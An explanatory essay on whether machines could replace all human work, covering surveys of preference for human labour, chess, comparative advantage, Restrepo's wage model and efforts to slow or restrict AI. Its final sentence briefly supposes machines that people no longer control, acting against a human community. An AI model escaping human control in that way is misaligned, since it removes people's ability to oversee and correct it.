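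Whether a machine can keep a promise on someone's behalf depends on whether the other person is counting on them or on the result. If a man has promised to visit his grandmother on Sunday and sends a robot instead, he has broken his promise, even if the robot is better company. If he promised only that her lawn would be mowed by Sunday, he can keep his promise by having a robot mow it.

A machine might know better than a voter which party would serve her interests, but if it chose for her without asking, she would have no say in how her country was governed. British law lets voters appoint a proxy to mark the ballot for them at the polling station, but the choice is still meant to be the voter's. A parliament could also give machines votes of their own, which would make each person's vote count for less.

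It is harder to say whether a machine could be someone's parent. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if AI went extremely well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes one of his more radical scenarios, in which AI is better even at parenting. Nannies and grandparents already feed, wash and comfort children without becoming their parents, so a machine could presumably do the same. Whether it could also be a parent depends on what makes someone a parent. A machine can't be a child's biological ancestor, but adoptive parents aren't either. If years of care and the child's attachment are enough, a machine that had brought up a child from birth might qualify.

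Bostrom thinks people in such a world could give themselves artificial purposes, such as winning a sports competition. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's account of the book, adds that some tasks can't be outsourced; someone who wants to honour a dead parent, for instance, may have to do it herself. Bostrom told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that he had long thought of his own field, philosophy, as having a deadline, because superintelligent AI or people with enhanced minds would make current efforts obsolete. That is true if the aim is to find the answer, but someone who wants to work it out for herself gains little from a machine's answer.

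People also do a great deal that they could pay others to do. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, notes that he uses retirement as an example of life without a job. Many retired people grow vegetables that would be cheaper to buy. The American Marketing Association's *Autonomous Products Make Our Lives Easier* (2023) describes research which found that robot vacuum cleaners and similar products can take away the meaning people find in chores, and that some consumers hesitate to buy them for that reason, though millions of others have bought them.

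Machines can't take over an activity that by definition requires a human, but people can lose interest in it. If spectators switched from human sprinters to robot races, robots would have taken over the job of entertaining the crowd, even though none had won a human race.

### How much people prefer human work

Most work isn't defined by who does it, so whether people keep doing it depends partly on what customers want. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (2021), tested whether customers care more about human work when a product helps them express who they are. They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed. The students read that a person or a supervised robot could do it with identical results. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (human), their average preference was 5.03 for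 getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one.

In the next experiment, 322 people imagined being doctors who wanted a printed poster of a skull. They saw the same two pictures, one labeled as designed by a person and the other by an algorithm, and the researchers swapped the labels for some participants. The human label raised a picture's attractiveness by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale when the poster was for decorating the office, but by only 1.05 points when it was for explaining anatomy. A third experiment, with 402 people, compared a painter with a drawing robot and had similar results. The purpose of the poster made a clear difference only to people who particularly wanted to be unlike others.

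The fourth experiment suggests why. Its 201 participants preferred human-made frames for their glasses but didn't care who made the lenses. They also wanted the frames to be more unusual than the lenses. That desire explained part of their preference, but ideas about love and quality did not. People apparently expect machines to make identical copies.

If that is the reason, the preference may not last, because a machine can make every frame different. Granulo and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept robots more readily if AI produced unique designs. They also think the preference might reverse where precision matters. All the choices were hypothetical, and none required participants to pay more or accept a worse product, so the experiments don't show how much people would give up for human work.

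Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that people would rather see workers replaced by other people than by robots, but when they imagine losing their own job, they would rather lose it to a robot. Being replaced by a robot hurts their self-esteem less, although they consider it a greater threat to their economic future.

### Which jobs Americans would keep for people

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations for their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. *Morally Repugnant AI* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the survey in more detail. Each person read the official descriptions of ten occupations and said whether AI should assist with the core tasks or take them over completely.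 They answered once for current AI and again for an imaginary AI that outperforms humans at much lower cost.

A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with current AI and in 58% with the imaginary AI. Most of the resistance was therefore about how well the machines worked, and it will probably weaken as they improve.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as one saying they would feel betrayed if they found out AI was doing the job. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally off limits if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average rating was above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this criterion, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) also lists funeral directors, athletes and artists. Many other occupations,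 such as baker and nuclear reactor operator, also lacked majority support for automation but drew weaker objections.

Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the study is a better guide to the overall pattern than to any particular job. Riley also warns that the answers are hypothetical and that people may feel differently once automation affects them. They might become more protective of jobs when their neighbours start losing them, or stop objecting to machine therapists once their friends have used one.

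The 12% could also be too low or too high a guide to what would stay human. It could be too low because customers choose individually, whatever the majority thinks. If one patient in ten insisted on a human therapist, nine-tenths of therapists might lose their jobs, but machines would not have fully replaced them. It could be too high because a job can stay human in name while machines take over its tasks one by one. Downes and colleagues spoke to an academic who let AI suggest the key points of a lecture but would not let it write the whole thing, because that wouldn't be her contribution. Another academic might let AI do more, or less.

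### Chess after the computers won

Chess is the best-known case of people continuing to do something that machines do better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today a program on a phone can beat any human. But the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and the two players in the 2024 world championship shared a prize fund of $2.5 million. Far fewer people watch computer chess championships, although the standard of play is much higher.

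Human chess depends on a rule that players may not consult a computer during a game, although professionals prepare with computers for months. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, the main international federation allows computers, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Human players can still make a small difference, but computers do most of the analysis.

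Few occupations resemble chess, because few customers care about the human effort behind what they buy. Machines have completely replaced the office workers who once did arithmetic all day, although a few enthusiasts still compete at mental calculation. Films with recorded sound put most cinema musicians out of work within a few years of 1927, because audiences had come for the film. People still go to concerts, at least partly for the musicians.

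The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that people would insist on a human if a machine were good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any time. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from the best medical treatment because it lacked "the human touch". It is hard to disagree about the child, because medicine has an aim that doesn't require a human. But people who go to confession may want forgiveness from a priest, and a machine could not become a priest, however skilled it was, unless their church accepted it as one.

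### Why a superior machine might leave work to people

Even customers who don't care who does the work might still employ people, if machine time is scarce. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo published in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose a machine is better than a hospital worker at both reading scans and washing patients:

| Output per hour | Scans read | Patients washed |
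|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 6 |
| Person | 6 | 3 |

A hospital has one machine and one worker, each available for ten hours a day, and thirty patients to wash. If the machine does everything, it washes the patients in five hours and reads 300 scans in the other five. If the worker washes the patients, which takes her all ten hours, the machine can read 600 scans. She is slower at both tasks, but in the time it takes to wash one patient, the machine could read ten scans, while she could read only two.

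An hour of her work saves half an hour of machine time, so the hospital will never pay her more than half the cost of an hour of machine time. If the machine costs £40 an hour, she can earn up to £20. If factories make so many machines that the price falls to £2, she can earn at most £1. She still has a comparative advantage in washing patients, but she can no longer live on what it pays. Instructing and checking her may also take machine time, and if that takes more than half an hour for each hour she works, the hospital has no reason to employ her.

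Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses must still have been relatively good at some tasks, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling. Unlike horses, people own property and vote, so they may have other income when their wages fall.

*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a comparison in which advanced AI is to humans as humans are to ants. Some people argue that the AI would still want to trade with humans, because its time has other uses. But people don't employ ants, partly because they can't tell an ant what to do, whereas humans would at least understand the AI's instructions.

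### What human work would be worth

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, works out where wages would settle. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through the machines they control, and that the world's computing capacity grows without limit. He counts a task as one computers can do if enough computing power would complete it, even though using computers for it might be wasteful.

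He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy and food production are likely bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. He proves that computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still work alongside them. If people alone produced food, for example, the supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and food would hold back the whole economy. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because the computing power needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

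If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the computing capacity of all the machines, H is the computing needed to reproduce everything people do at work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before such AI exists, more machines can make people's work more valuable. Once it exists, people's work only adds to the machines' work. A worker's wage is then A times the computing needed to reproduce her most demanding task. Someone doing supplementary work that only people do earns less than that, since otherwise a computer would take over. In the hospital example, the worker's pay fell along with the price of machine time. In Restrepo's model, this price stops falling at A, because extra computing can always be used to do more of every essential kind of work.

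Wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing, while the economy grows along with the computing power of machines, Q. Workers' share of income can't exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOPS for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers, which would make the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Eight billion brains would have between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 FLOPS. If computers reached 10^28 FLOPS, workers could receive at most about 1% of income on the low estimate, or 44% on the high one. At 10^54, which he gives as a possible long-run figure, their share would be practically zero. These calculations assume that a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same job. If engineers found a way to do one person's job with a tenth of the computing, while other work took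 as much as before, that person's wage would fall to about a tenth of its previous level.

Average wages in the model are never lower than they were before AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced. In a competitive economy, such a move can't raise total output, because people would already have made it if it did. The workers must therefore be producing at least as much where they are, and in this model they earn what they produce.

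That argument covers the average, so a translator could still end up much poorer. It also assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, but argues that AI would help increase the supply of such resources and that wages and rents together would still rise. Someone who owns no land would gain little from rising rents, though.

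The limit on wages also depends on his assumption that enough computing can substitute for a human. If some people would accept only a human priest or footballer, competition from machines could not hold down wages for that work, and rich owners of computers might pay these workers very well. But this demand could support only as many workers as those customers wanted.

Restrepo's title refers to something he thinks workers would lose besides income. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, nobody would miss them. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, argues that inventors can profit from making work less meaningful. Suppose a carpenter accepts £15 an hour because her work feels needed, but would want £20 if it didn't. Once a machine can do the job, her work no longer feels needed and she wants £20, so the machine's developer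 can charge more. An invention can therefore be profitable even if it leaves people worse off overall.

### Choosing not to build or use the machines

Chalmers allows that defeaters, such as a ban or a decision not to go ahead, could keep people from building machines far more intelligent than themselves. He assumes that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, but he thinks facts about AI alone can't guarantee either condition. Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of superintelligence therefore depends on how likely the defeaters are.

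People can also build machines and then restrict what they do. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although therapists may still use it for administrative work. SUFE Academic Newsletter mentions genetically modified crops, nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research as useful technologies that public opposition held back at first.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. In March 2023 an open letter had asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company announced such a pause.

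Competition makes it difficult to hold back from automating, even for people who want to. Suppose two accountancy firms each make £3 million a year with human staff. If one automates, it makes £5 million by undercutting the other, which makes nothing. If both automate, prices fall and they make £2 million each. Each firm earns more by automating, regardless of what the other does, so both automate and end up making less than before. AI companies and governments can be in the same position when each would rather slow down but fears that a rival won't.

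An agreement can solve this problem if the parties can check that everyone is keeping it. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but no one has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people want it very much. Machines that do all human work would be far more profitable than cloned people, and a secret computing project might be easier to hide than a cloned child.

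A single community that kept doing its own work would be enough to prevent full replacement, whereas preventing the machines from being built would require restraint everywhere, for as long as anyone could build them. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and most of their communities still farm with horses, although tractors have been available for a century. Such a community would need land, however, and high land prices in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have already pushed many Amish families out of farming. It would also need to be left alone by neighbours with far more powerful machines, or by the machines themselves if people no longer controlled them.
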